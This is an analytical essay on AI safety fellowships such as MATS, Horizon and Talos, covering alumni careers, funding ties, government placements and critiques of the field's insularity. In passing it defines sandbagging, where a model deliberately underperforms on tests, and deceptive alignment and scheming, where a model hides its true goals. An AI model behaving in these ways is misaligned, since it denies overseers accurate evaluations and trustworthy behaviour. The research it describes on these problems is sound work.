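The count of conference papers comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), a co-authorship study of whether AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers. Both fields aim to reduce harm from AI, but ethics research concentrates on present harms such as bias and unfair decisions. Ethics researchers often complain that talk of existential risk distracts from these harms, while some engineers reply that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model.

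Roytburg and Miller gathered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, most of them on machine learning or language processing and three on ethics, fairness or security. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the matches. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that were about safety, from 0 (only ethics terms) to 1 (only safety terms). They counted 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones.

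They then linked authors who had written a paper together. To keep the network from becoming too sparse, they dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people. To see how much of the pattern could be chance, they shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors many times and measured the network again.

| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Co-author ties within one field | 83.1% | About 50% |
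| Safety–ethics pairs linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest safety–ethics paths through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest safety–ethics paths through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |

The 50 percent in the first row is what random pairing would give for two groups of about the sizes in the study, so 83 percent is a strong separation. The differences in the other rows are smaller. Roytburg and Miller stress that a few well-connected people hold the two fields together, but those people would be almost as important if the labels were random. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share in the last row fell to 50.8 percent, compared with 47.5 percent when the labels were shuffled. Most of this dependence on a few people seems to be a general feature of the co-authorship network rather than specific to safety and ethics.

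The 83 percent may also exclude authors who had used both kinds of terms, the people most likely to connect the two fields. These authors, who had mixed scores, make up just over half of the total (2,328 of 4,564). Yet the published shares fit together exactly if the network has only two groups, since within-field ties of 73.5 percent for safety authors and 68.2 percent for ethics authors then give 83.1 percent overall. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left the mixed authors out of this measure or assigned each of them to one side.

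The study can't show how closed the AI safety community is. It includes 9,634 authors who wrote only about safety, while Kairos and Constellation put the number of researchers in the field at a few thousand. Most of the 9,634 probably have no connection to MATS, LessWrong or effective altruism. If a MATS fellow wrote a paper with a robotics professor from outside the community, it would count as a tie within safety. At most, the results suggest that alumni seldom write papers with ethics researchers, provided alumni behave like other safety authors.

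Alumni may not behave like the other researchers, and the study would miss many of them. It excludes preprints and forum posts, where much of their work appears, and people with only one conference paper, which is often all that recent fellows have. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because writing a paper together is a clearer sign of engagement than a citation, which may be a passing mention. But co-authorship doesn't show who reads a paper. An ethics researcher may use a safety paper every week without ever writing one with its author.

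The little evidence on alumni's co-authors suggests that many collaborate with people they met through the program. In the 2024 survey, 63 percent of respondents had met a research collaborator through MATS, and 46 percent wanted to meet more. One paper MATS features, on chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, has 19 authors, and MATS credits one of them, Meg Tong, as its fellow. One of Tong's 18 co-authors, Ethan Perez of Anthropic, has mentored at MATS, so a study that counted everyone except fellows as an outsider would overstate how much fellows work with people outside the program.

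## How many go into government and policy?

Few alumni of the research fellowships seem to work in government, though no program has published the share. The Horizon fellowship in Washington reports that over 90 percent of its alumni have gone into policy or government, and Talos in Brussels reports 70 percent in AI policy or safety. Both figures include think tanks, so the share working in government is lower, and probably much lower for Talos.

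People reach government through two kinds of program. Research fellowships such as MATS and GovAI pay a stipend for a few months of research, and fellows apply for government jobs afterwards. Placement fellowships put fellows in a public office or think tank and pay their salaries while they work there. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay also separates research-focused programs from Talos and Tarbell, which prioritize placements.

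### From a research fellowship to a government job

The research fellowships in policy work much like MATS. IAPS offered its 2026 fellows $15,000, and senior fellows $22,000, for three months of full-time work with a policy expert. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* followed the same format as its London fellowship. IAPS gives some people extra money while they change careers, but they have to find their own government jobs.

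MATS does not report how many of its alumni work in government. Of the eight employers it named in its 2025 count, only the UK AI Security Institute was a government body. Joseph Bloom, who worked under Neel Nanda at MATS in the winter of 2023–24, is now the institute's Head of Model Transparency. According to MATS, Bloom's work covers the risk of losing control of AI systems and ways to monitor and interpret them. Bloom's team recently published research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

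Bloom could do similar research at Anthropic or Apollo Research. Other MATS alumni work on policy without working for a government. One studies how countries could check that others are keeping an agreement to restrain AI. A count of alumni in government would therefore include some researchers whose daily work is technical and miss many people trying to influence governments.

For the nine fellowships in Clay's data, government's share must be below 40 percent, because all safety jobs outside nonprofits make up at most that much. Even a low share might be unusually high. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluation, puts the share of AI PhD graduates who enter government at less than 1 percent. One percent of MATS's 446 pre-2026 alumni would be four or five people, though the comparison is loose because most MATS alumni have no PhD.

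GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* (2026) lists the American, British and EU governments first among the places GovAI alumni have gone, ahead of AI companies, think tanks and universities. GovAI's annual report for 2025 gives the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind as examples of where alumni went that year. These three examples may not be typical, since Clay found 118 GovAI alumni on LinkedIn.

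In *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, IAPS also mentions government as a category, but the seven employers it names are all outside government. RAND, the Institute for Progress and the Center for Health Security are think tanks or research centers that also work on subjects other than AI. The other four (the AI Futures Project, the Future of Life Institute, the Future Society and IAPS itself) work mainly on AI and are much closer to the AI safety community.

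People also move from government into these fellowships. Of the 28 people listed in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, nine had careers in a national government or its armed forces, and two of the students had worked in Congress. At least three were still in public service when they joined. At the UK AI Security Institute, Ben Carroll leads work with national security bodies. Jack He helped set up Australia's AI Safety Institute, and Fabio Garcia is a pilot in the US Marine Corps.

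If Carroll stays at the institute, IAPS will have an alumnus in government who was already there. But someone like Carroll may matter more than a new recruit to the question of whether the community is isolated, because Carroll had worked in the Ministry of Defence and on AI regulation before joining the fellowship. Calvin Duff spent ten years in the British Foreign Office before joining IAPS, but had also just finished a GovAI fellowship. Two other members of the class had completed MATS.

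### Fellowships that place people directly

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the largest placement fellowship. According to its call for the 2027 cohort, published in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), fellows train part time and online from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write policy memos. In April and May they choose which offices to approach, while Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews. They usually start work in the summer. Junior fellows stay for six months and the others for a year, with a possible second term.

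Horizon pays a base salary of $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows, while the host organization directs their work. Nearly everyone finds a host, and most get several offers. But a congressional office gets a full-time specialist without paying for one, so the offer of a permanent job is a better sign that the office values the person's work than the offer of a placement.

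Horizon said in a job advertisement from early 2026 that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training and placing another 35 that year. Hosts have included the State and Commerce departments, the military research agency DARPA, the Senate Commerce Committee, and think tanks such as the Carnegie Endowment. Nine fellows had worked in the offices of Republican members of Congress and six in those of Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Those 15 are less than a fifth of the 80, and Horizon hasn't published how the rest divide between committees, federal agencies and think tanks.

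Some fellows belong in more than one of these groups. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World* profiles a fellow who was due to start at a think tank, the Council on Strategic Risks, and then move to the executive branch. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks, so a larger junior class would raise Horizon's total without adding anyone to government.

When Horizon had placed just over 50 people, Founders Pledge reported that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. By July 2026, Horizon claimed that over 90 percent of its alumni had "transitioned to full-time roles in policy and government". Some decline is natural as a program grows. But the newer wording, like that of LASR Labs, could include people who have since left. It also combines think tanks with government, so a fellow who spends a year at RAND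 and then joins its staff counts as a success without ever having held a government job.

Horizon has also started to place people who already know government. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes a program that sends experienced specialists to executive branch offices to work on AI security. The program pays $170,000 to more than $200,000, or at least $250,000 for senior fellows, and prefers people who have held a security clearance. If Horizon counts these fellows as alumni, the share of its alumni in government will probably rise, but partly because many of them will have worked there before the fellowship.

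Talos places people in Europe. Its fellows join an eight-week reading group and attend a one-week summit in Brussels, and Talos then matches the strongest with paid placements. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that hosts some fellows, says placements last four to six months and that Talos pays for them. A six-month junior placement costs Talos €20,000.

In a funding appeal, Talos Network reported that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70 percent) had moved into roles that contribute directly to AI policy and safety. The 58 include people at the European Commission, the UK AI Security Institute and more than a dozen think tanks, but Talos gives no separate count for government. It mentions a network of over 100 alumni, so the 83 may leave out recent graduates. Talos calls its record "independently validated" by an 80,000 Hours survey that ranked it second worldwide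 as a source of AI policy talent. That survey covered the hiring needs of AI safety organizations, so it is good evidence of Talos's reputation in that community but not among governments.

Talos placements are mostly outside government. Of the 13 hosts Talos names, only OECD.AI, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is an intergovernmental body. The others are think tanks, advocacy groups and similar nonprofits.

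One reason is that most of the Talos budget has come from Coefficient Giving, and public bodies may be unwilling or unable to accept staff whose whole salary comes from one American donor. Talos therefore asked other donors for €200,000, partly to pay for placements in European government institutions. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a $129,000 grant to Talos (*Talos Network*, 2026). The institute is itself an American nonprofit concerned with AI risk and one of the 13 hosts, so this second donor comes from within the network.

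| Program | Who pays the fellow | Alumni counted | Reported outcome | Public employers it names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | MATS, by stipend | About 446 | 75% in alignment, transparency and security | UK AI Security Institute |
| GovAI | GovAI, by stipend | | | US Senate, UK AI Security Institute |
| IAPS | IAPS, by stipend | | | |
| Horizon | Horizon, by salary during the placement | | Over 90% in policy and government | State Department, Department of War, a biotechnology commission |
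| Talos | Talos, during the placement | 83 | 70% in AI policy or safety | European Commission, UK AI Security Institute |

### The AI institutes in London, Brussels and Washington

The programs name the UK AI Security Institute more often than any other government employer. MATS, GovAI, Talos, LASR Labs, Pivotal, ERA and ML4Good all list alumni there, but most don't give a number. Nobody seems to have published the number or share of the institute's staff who came through a community program.

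Talos and ML4Good both have alumni at the EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for the most capable models. Neither program says how many. Even a few people could matter in an office with such a specialized job, but the available information doesn't show whether they are junior staff or run part of it.

The evidence is thinnest for the British institute's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center is part of the Department of Commerce, where Horizon has placed fellows, but Horizon's list of hosts doesn't show whether any fellow has worked at the center. The one Commerce placement the Washington Examiner describes was at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls.

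### The dispute over funder-backed fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying for more than a dozen fellows through Horizon. The three senators who led the work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another senator, Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

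Some critics objected to the ideas they expected the fellows to bring. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Raji also argued that licensing would strengthen OpenAI and Anthropic, because only a few companies could meet the terms of a license.

Others objected to the arrangement itself, though the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay people who work in the government. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has an interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was backing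 the fellows. He compared the program to a pro-Israel lobby group using a foundation to supply Congress with foreign policy staff.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship pursued no policy goals, did not select people for their views on AI risk, and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Its spokesperson pointed out that other groups, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

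The reply about selection is less convincing for the first class than for later ones. Open Philanthropy presented those 15 people as the first class of "our Technology Policy Fellowship". In a document last updated in August 2022, it said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. By the time of the Politico article, Horizon's fellowship page no longer included that language.

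The charge of secrecy was partly exaggerated. Fortune (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence" across Washington, but Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. Skaggs made the narrower and better point that someone dealing with a Horizon fellow might not know where Horizon's money came from.

Stretton's objection is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on anyone having bad motives. Several congressional offices replied that senior staff supervised the fellows and that the senator or committee made the decisions. That is a real safeguard, but offices take fellows because they lack technical expertise, so the supervisors may not be able to judge the fellows' advice. The same problem arises with lobbyists, who also offer free expertise and usually have a more direct financial interest.

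Later events make it doubtful that the network ever "took over" Washington. Politico reported that tech industry lobbyists were gaining the upper hand. After months of talks with IBM and its allies, Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House AI Task Force, said more lawmakers were openly doubting that advanced models were so dangerous. He called licensing "the wrong path".

The Washington Examiner revived the criticism in November 2025 with a different example, the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Two Horizon fellows had worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying the best chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. Many national security conservatives want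 such controls, so Banks could well have introduced the bill without a fellow.

The article added little evidence that the fellows follow a common line. Its quotation from Stretton had appeared in Politico two years earlier. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagreed about export controls. Some fellows have published essays against the idea that AI could cause an apocalypse. The complaint had also changed since 2023, when critics feared that the fellows would help large AI companies, whereas export controls limit what the chipmaker Nvidia can sell.

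In 2023, Zwetsloot did not answer Politico's question about how much of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, shows $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million, or 39 percent. Another 58 percent came through three organizations that pass on money from donors the filings needn't identify. Good Ventures may therefore have provided anywhere from 39 percent to nearly all of the money.

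In 2026 the argument spread from congressional fellows to other groups. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, accused organizations that warn about AI of relying on backers close to Anthropic. Effective altruists also helped start Humans First, a campaign aimed at supporters of President Trump. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, some Trump allies wondered whether the campaign was a front for wealthy donors. Meanwhile, Horizon recruited its largest class and began its rapid response program for the executive branch, which suggests that the criticism has not deterred many offices.

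Both sides agree that Congress accepts outside help because it lacks enough technology expertise of its own. Moran (2026) argues in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that Congress should rebuild the in-house technology staff it lost in 1995. Zwetsloot said much the same in 2023 and hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary.

### Does a government post take someone outside the network?

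Whether a post connects the community with the wider world depends on who pays for it and who else works there. Bloom has a government salary but works at an institute that recruits from at least seven of the programs. Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes* profiles Charlie Mlcek, who went straight from an economics degree to the House Energy and Commerce Committee as a Horizon fellow. Horizon pays Mlcek, but the committee's members answer to voters, and most of its staff presumably have no link to AI safety. Bloom is more independent of the community's funders, but Mlcek probably spends more time at work with people outside the community.

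Training in the network is a poor reason to discount someone's government post. Economists in a finance ministry often studied in the same few departments and recommend each other for jobs, yet they clearly work for the government. There is more reason for concern when one network trains people, pays them and supplies the managers who hire them, because then nobody outside it may have tested their judgment. An open civil service competition does test it, but a Horizon placement is a weaker test because the host chooses from a group Horizon has already selected and pays nothing for the person.

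A placement alone is therefore modest evidence of integration, and a job offer from the host is much better evidence. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its AI fellow full time after the fellow worked mainly on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law about semiconductors and research. The two fellows who worked on export controls also received offers to stay in government. Moves between think tanks are weaker evidence. For example, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which has hosted Horizon fellows, received $55 million from Open Philanthropy before it opened, so a fellow who takes a job there may still depend on the same funder.

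Horizon could provide much stronger evidence by counting how many alumni have government jobs several years after it stops paying them. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories* describes a Harvard study that did something similar for more than 2,000 applicants to four American fellowships. In the year after the program, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to have a government job than finalists who weren't selected, and they were still more likely to have one up to eight years after starting.

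## How much of the flow returns to the same community, and does that matter?

Roughly half of fellowship alumni seem to work for the AI safety community's organizations or live on its grants. About 80 percent of MATS alumni would count as staying in the community if it were defined to include everyone who works on AI safety, including people at companies, universities and government bodies. Critics take such figures as evidence that the community is a closed circle, while defenders reply that a young field has to staff itself first.

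MATS doesn't seem to have published a full breakdown of its alumni by sector, but Kidd gave part of one in the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*. About 22 percent of alumni were doing safety work at for-profit companies. That figure includes start-ups, so the share on frontier safety teams must be lower. If 80 percent of alumni work in AI safety, the remaining 58 percent of alumni are at nonprofits, universities and public bodies, or do research on their own.

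### Jobs and grants

Nonprofit jobs are probably the main route back into the community. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, most of the roughly 520 alumni in AI safety were at nonprofits, and those at nonprofits made up more than 40 percent of everyone in the dataset.

Some nonprofits hire people they have already mentored. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety student team and met Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, at a retreat. Kaufman applied to MATS, spent the fellowship at Redwood, and took time off from college to stay on. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Kaufman says that talking to Shlegeris in a hot tub probably led to the job. Redwood had months to see how Kaufman worked, but after Harvard, nobody outside the community had to evaluate him.

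Grants keep other alumni in the community. In MATS's 2024 survey, 29 percent of respondents were doing alignment research independently, which is usually funded by grants. MATS asked about funding directly in its third-quarter 2025 survey, and by its analysis, about 49 of 106 respondents had received some since the program. That included 33 of the 43 whose latest cohort, counting extensions, was in summer 2024 or earlier, and 16 of the 63 from later cohorts.

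Recent alumni have had less time to win a grant, and the analyst counted a missing answer as a no. Grants may also have become less necessary as employers have grown. The survey doesn't distinguish a stipend for one researcher from money for a new organization, so some of the 49 people may not be independent researchers.

A few alumni go back into training. Clay found that 11.1 percent did another fellowship afterwards, and one respondent to MATS's 2024 survey had moved on to a project at AI Safety Camp.

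### Organizations founded by alumni

According to *Apply to MATS 9.0*, the call for the winter 2026 program, 10 percent of the alumni who finished before 2025 had co-founded AI safety or security start-ups that were still active. That is about 30 people but fewer organizations, since some had several founders. In a fundraising appeal, Kidd described the 10 percent as founders of "AI safety orgs or teams", a looser standard because a team can exist inside someone else's company. MATS and PIBBSS both list Simplex among their successes, so adding up the founders from each program would count some people twice.

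The best-known case is Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. Someone handed Hobbhahn Bostrom's *Superintelligence* during the first week of university in 2015, and Hobbhahn went on to study machine learning to prepare for safety work. In 2022 Hobbhahn received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to do safety research on the side, then paused a PhD to join MATS under Evan Hubinger.

At MATS, Hobbhahn decided that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but doesn't, and that nobody was building tests for it. Apollo set out to build them. MATS gave Hobbhahn time to experiment and a place to find Apollo's first team members, and Hubinger encouraged the plan. AI safety donors provided the starting capital. Hobbhahn told MATS that founders need to know and trust each other, and that the program let them watch one another's research without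 committing to anything.

Timaeus also began in Hubinger's stream. Jesse Hoogland was working on deceptive AI there and became interested in how AI systems develop during training. That interest led to the conferences behind Timaeus's research agenda, including one on alignment and singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn.

At least four of the alumni featured on the MATS website had Hubinger as a mentor: Hobbhahn, Hoogland, Johannes Treutlein and Nina Panickssery. Some overlap is unsurprising, because MATS chose whom to feature and Hubinger was its first mentor. But the overlap still shows how much one person's judgment can affect a small field, since Hubinger helped select these people, trained them, and encouraged at least one to start an organization that now employs others.

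New organizations can also bring in outsiders. Kidd lists Theorem, which alumni co-founded, among venture-backed AI security start-ups. Venture investors expect a return, and a company needs customers, who may never have heard of LessWrong. Another alumnus evaluated GPT-4 for METR before its release, then co-founded PRISM Eval and presented its automated testing system at the Paris AI summit. That person's next company, WeaveMind, is at Seldon Lab, an AI safety incubator. Anyone who counts founders as staying in the community would include all of these alumni, though some of them deal with far more outsiders than a Redwood researcher does.

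### Alumni who become mentors, staff and grantmakers

Other alumni besides Kidd and Panickssery now help train newcomers. Hobbhahn has also mentored at MATS, and Joseph Bloom supervised a published project at LASR Labs. No program seems to publish the share of its mentors who are alumni, so it is unclear whether such cases are typical.

Program staff also move between organizations in the field. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that Oliver Zhang, one of the two founders of MATS, left to start the Center for AI Safety with Dan Hendrycks. Other former staff have relaunched the Astra Fellowship or moved to Anthropic, where one manages outside partnerships on AI safety. A career guide on the EA Forum warns that field-building jobs count for relatively little with employers outside AI safety, which may give people who run programs another reason to stay.

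Some alumni end up at the funders. Catherine Brewer did the ERA fellowship (then called CERI) and the GovAI fellowship, and now works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving. Thomas Larsen, a MATS alumnus, helps manage the Long-Term Future Fund, which has paid for MATS extensions. The numbers are small, but a grantmaker can influence far more careers than an ordinary employee.

People also move in the other direction, from funders to mentoring. MATS currently lists at least three people from Coefficient Giving as mentors, along with the chief executive of BlueDot Impact. But its list also includes the leader of a protein chemistry group at Oxford and the head of a biotech start-up. Biosecurity is one of MATS's newer tracks, and many biology experts were already working outside the AI safety community. Outside mentors are much harder to find for a topic like deceptive alignment, because few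 people outside that community study it.

### One funder at several stages

Coefficient Giving pays for much of this system. Its capacity-building team, which funds efforts to bring people into the field, gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to Bergal, a team member. The money also goes to work on other catastrophic risks, though the team now focuses mostly on AI. The team's 11 staff make up a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers.

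One person can encounter this funder repeatedly:

| Stage | Example | Coefficient Giving's part |
|---|---|---|
| Career advice | 80,000 Hours | Funder |
| Introductory course | BlueDot Impact | Funder |
| Fellowship | MATS | Funder, and employer of some mentors |
| Extension | MATS, spring 2024 | Paid for fellows, as did the Long-Term Future Fund |
| Shared office | Constellation | Funder |
| Job | Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Gave $55 million before the center opened |

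Nobody has published how many alumni go through several of these stages on Coefficient Giving's money. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving has also given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what the funder calls navigating transformative AI, including nonprofits, universities and individual researchers. That figure may overlap with the $150 million. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so Transformer's critique of the community's insularity, one of the most detailed, came from inside the same funding network.

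Some other donors also have close ties to the programs they fund. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, has donated to MATS and recommended it for funding from another donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MATS also sponsors his podcast. When Labenz interviewed Kidd, they joked about the circular flow of money between them. Labenz disclosed all of this, and the interview wasn't part of the sponsorship, but he isn't an independent source on MATS.

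Fellowships, grants and nonprofit jobs are less independent routes back into the community than they appear, because they share a funder. If Coefficient Giving lost money or changed its priorities, all three could shrink at once, leaving alumni with fewer alternatives when they most needed them. The field has already lost one large donor. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes how the FTX Future Fund rapidly expanded the community in 2022 and dissolved the same year, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

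Transformer reports that American federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so most organizations turn to philanthropists worried about AI. The resulting concentration of funding doesn't show that anyone has kept other donors out. More independent funders would be healthier, but a nonprofit can't create them by refusing the money available now.

### Putting a number on the return flow

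The E–I index measures how far a group's ties point outward:

E–I = (outside − inside) / (outside + inside)

The E-I index is −1 if all ties are inside the group, +1 if all are outside, and 0 if they are evenly split. Network researchers usually apply it to relationships between people. Here, each alum has one tie, to an employer or to independent research.

Kidd's figures allow a partial calculation for MATS. Of every 100 alumni, 22 do safety work at companies, 58 do safety work elsewhere, and 18 have jobs outside AI safety. The last two have no job, so they drop out. Some of the 58 work at universities or in government, but MATS hasn't said how many. Let *g* be that number. If the community consists only of nonprofits and independent researchers, 58 − *g* alumni are inside and 40 + *g* are outside, so

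E–I = (2*g* − 18) / 98.

Moving the 22 company employees inside changes it to

E–I = (2*g* − 62) / 98.

If everyone who works on AI safety is inside, *g* no longer matters. There are 80 people inside and 18 outside, which gives −0.63.

If most MATS alumni in safety work are at nonprofits, as in the larger group in Clay's data, then more than 40 of the 80 work at them and *g* must be below 18. MATS could differ from the other fellowships, so this limit is only approximate.

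| Who counts as inside | *g* = 0 | *g* = 9 | *g* = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and independent researchers | −0.18 | 0.00 | +0.18 |
| The same, plus safety staff at companies | −0.63 | −0.45 | −0.27 |
| Everyone working on AI safety | −0.63 | −0.63 | −0.63 |

If companies count as outside the community, MATS alumni could lean slightly toward it or slightly away from it, depending on *g*. If company safety staff count as inside, alumni lean toward the community for any believable value of *g*. How those 22 people are counted therefore matters more than anything MATS could reveal about universities and government.

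In the spring 2024 extension, 12 of the 18 respondents can be classified as inside or outside the community, though the group is tiny. Seven were inside (six independent researchers and one person at a technical safety organization) and five were outside (four PhD students and one person in industry outside AI safety). The index is therefore (5 − 7) / 12, or −0.17. If the PhD students count as inside, because they came through MATS and may be studying alignment, it falls to (1 − 11) / 12, or −0.83.

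Both calculations use the same 12 people in the same jobs, but the group looks almost balanced or almost completely closed off depending on how doctorates are classified. Reclassifying one person moves the index by 0.17, so it is far too sensitive to support fine comparisons. Adding two other alumni whom MATS mentions, the co-founder of Decode Research and someone in a technical job outside safety at a frontier company, changes the two results to −0.14 and −0.71.

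Zero isn't a natural standard for jobs either, because almost all jobs are outside AI safety and people who chose at random would score close to +1. A medical school whose graduates all became doctors would score −1 if the whole profession counted as inside, and few people would call that insular. The −0.63 in the bottom row mostly shows that people trained for AI safety go on to work in it. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of ties among co-authors were within one field, which converts to −0.66. That is stronger evidence of separation, because random pairing would have produced about 0.

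### Does the circle narrow the questions people ask?

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community's recruitment and its research reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and still reads the forums' safety papers after work. Although the student has left the university club, the community still shapes how they think about AI. On this view, sending alumni into companies, universities and government gives the community's ideas wider influence without making the community more open, so a high E–I index would not be reassuring.

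According to *Studying People to Study AI*, other scholars have criticized AI safety's ties to effective altruism and rationalism for encouraging people to think alike and excluding outside voices. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* raises the concern that a fairly small group has an outsized effect on policy. It proposes that researchers publish their materials and document their methods so that outsiders can challenge the results. This would help even if every alumnus stayed in the community.

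Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out step by step what happens inside a model, is the critics' best example of a research topic that spread through the network. Dan Hendrycks called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Hendrycks is an insider himself, having founded the Center for AI Safety with a founder of MATS. Some researchers in language processing told Transformer that newly trained people ignore mainstream academic venues and rediscover existing methods.

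The alumni record partly supports this. Interpretability featured in about half of the final presentations in MATS's winter 2023–24 program, a large share for one approach. But Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work and MATS added other subjects, so a closed job market hadn't locked in that focus. Apollo and Timaeus each grew out of a question that their founders thought others were neglecting. Both still start from the community's concern that advanced AI could be disastrous, so they are examples of new research directions within a shared worldview.

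Research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, may be more vulnerable to its researchers' shared expectations. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who warn that many of the papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect very powerful AI soon. The group compares this with ape language research fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behavior. The danger is real, but the job figures can't show how often it has led to a wrong result. To find out, a skeptical team would have to repeat the experiments.

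Insiders disagree about MATS's choice of mentors. One critic in the discussion of Kidd's essay wrote that the program had dropped nearly everyone working on the real alignment problems and added many mentors who work on easier but useless problems. Kidd replied that the complaint was about two mentors and that a committee, which included experts in those mentors' field, had advised on the decision. Kidd admitted that choosing the committee introduces some bias. The critic later called MATS the most impressively run organization they had encountered, but still thought it followed the field's mistaken priorities.

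To counter such bias, MATS deliberately picks some mentors for their different views. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the program acts like an index fund, supporting many theories of how AI could go well, including a few long shots. Kidd also said that most of the field's money and people go to one approach, building AI systems that are safe enough to help do alignment research. If the jobs after MATS are concentrated in that approach, supporting a wide range of views within the program can't do much to change that.

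Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, has almost the opposite worry from Ahmed's. He claimed that by the end of a recent MATS program, half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd rejected this. Someone who attended in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 said that a few people in the later group had barely thought about the question, but most were very concerned. If Habryka is even partly right, MATS is bringing in people who don't share the community's founding beliefs. That weakens the charge that everyone thinks alike, although a fellow can still learn those beliefs during the program or at a later job.

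### Do outside experts stay away?

Personal connections make it easier to get into this community. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that someone the team already knows is much easier to consider than a stranger, who needs vetting. The Alignment Forum requires people to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. An established scientist with little spare time may not find it worthwhile to build a reputation by posting on LessWrong.

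One applicant who was new to AI, with no PhD or coding experience, wrote that it was extremely hard to find a MATS mentor who would support open-ended thinking about intelligence, and that most seemed to want help testing specific hypotheses. A mentor in the program agreed that fellows' careers benefit most from projects with something clear to show. The preference for such projects probably discourages unusual thinkers inside the community as much as those outside it.

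Placement figures can't settle whether outsiders face an unfair barrier, because they cover only people who got into the programs. The missing figure is the share of new staff at safety nonprofits who never took part in a community program. The recruiter's London sample gives a rough equivalent for Anthropic, where most of the engineers sampled had not come from MATS. Nonprofits with smaller budgets and more specialized work may depend much more on the programs.

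Kidd's essay also prompted a field-builder to complain that several capable organizers had given up on the community because it treated operations staff as less important than researchers. Such people would appear in placement figures as alumni outside the field, if they appeared at all. A program could lose useful outsiders this way without anyone deciding to exclude them.

### Are the defenders' reasons still good?

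In 2018, very few people could teach alignment research, which was a strong reason to build a tight network. That reason is weaker now. MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022 but only 27 percent of applicants for the winter 2026 program. Kidd wrote that mentor applications were growing 2.2-fold a year, faster than applications from fellows, which were growing 1.8-fold.

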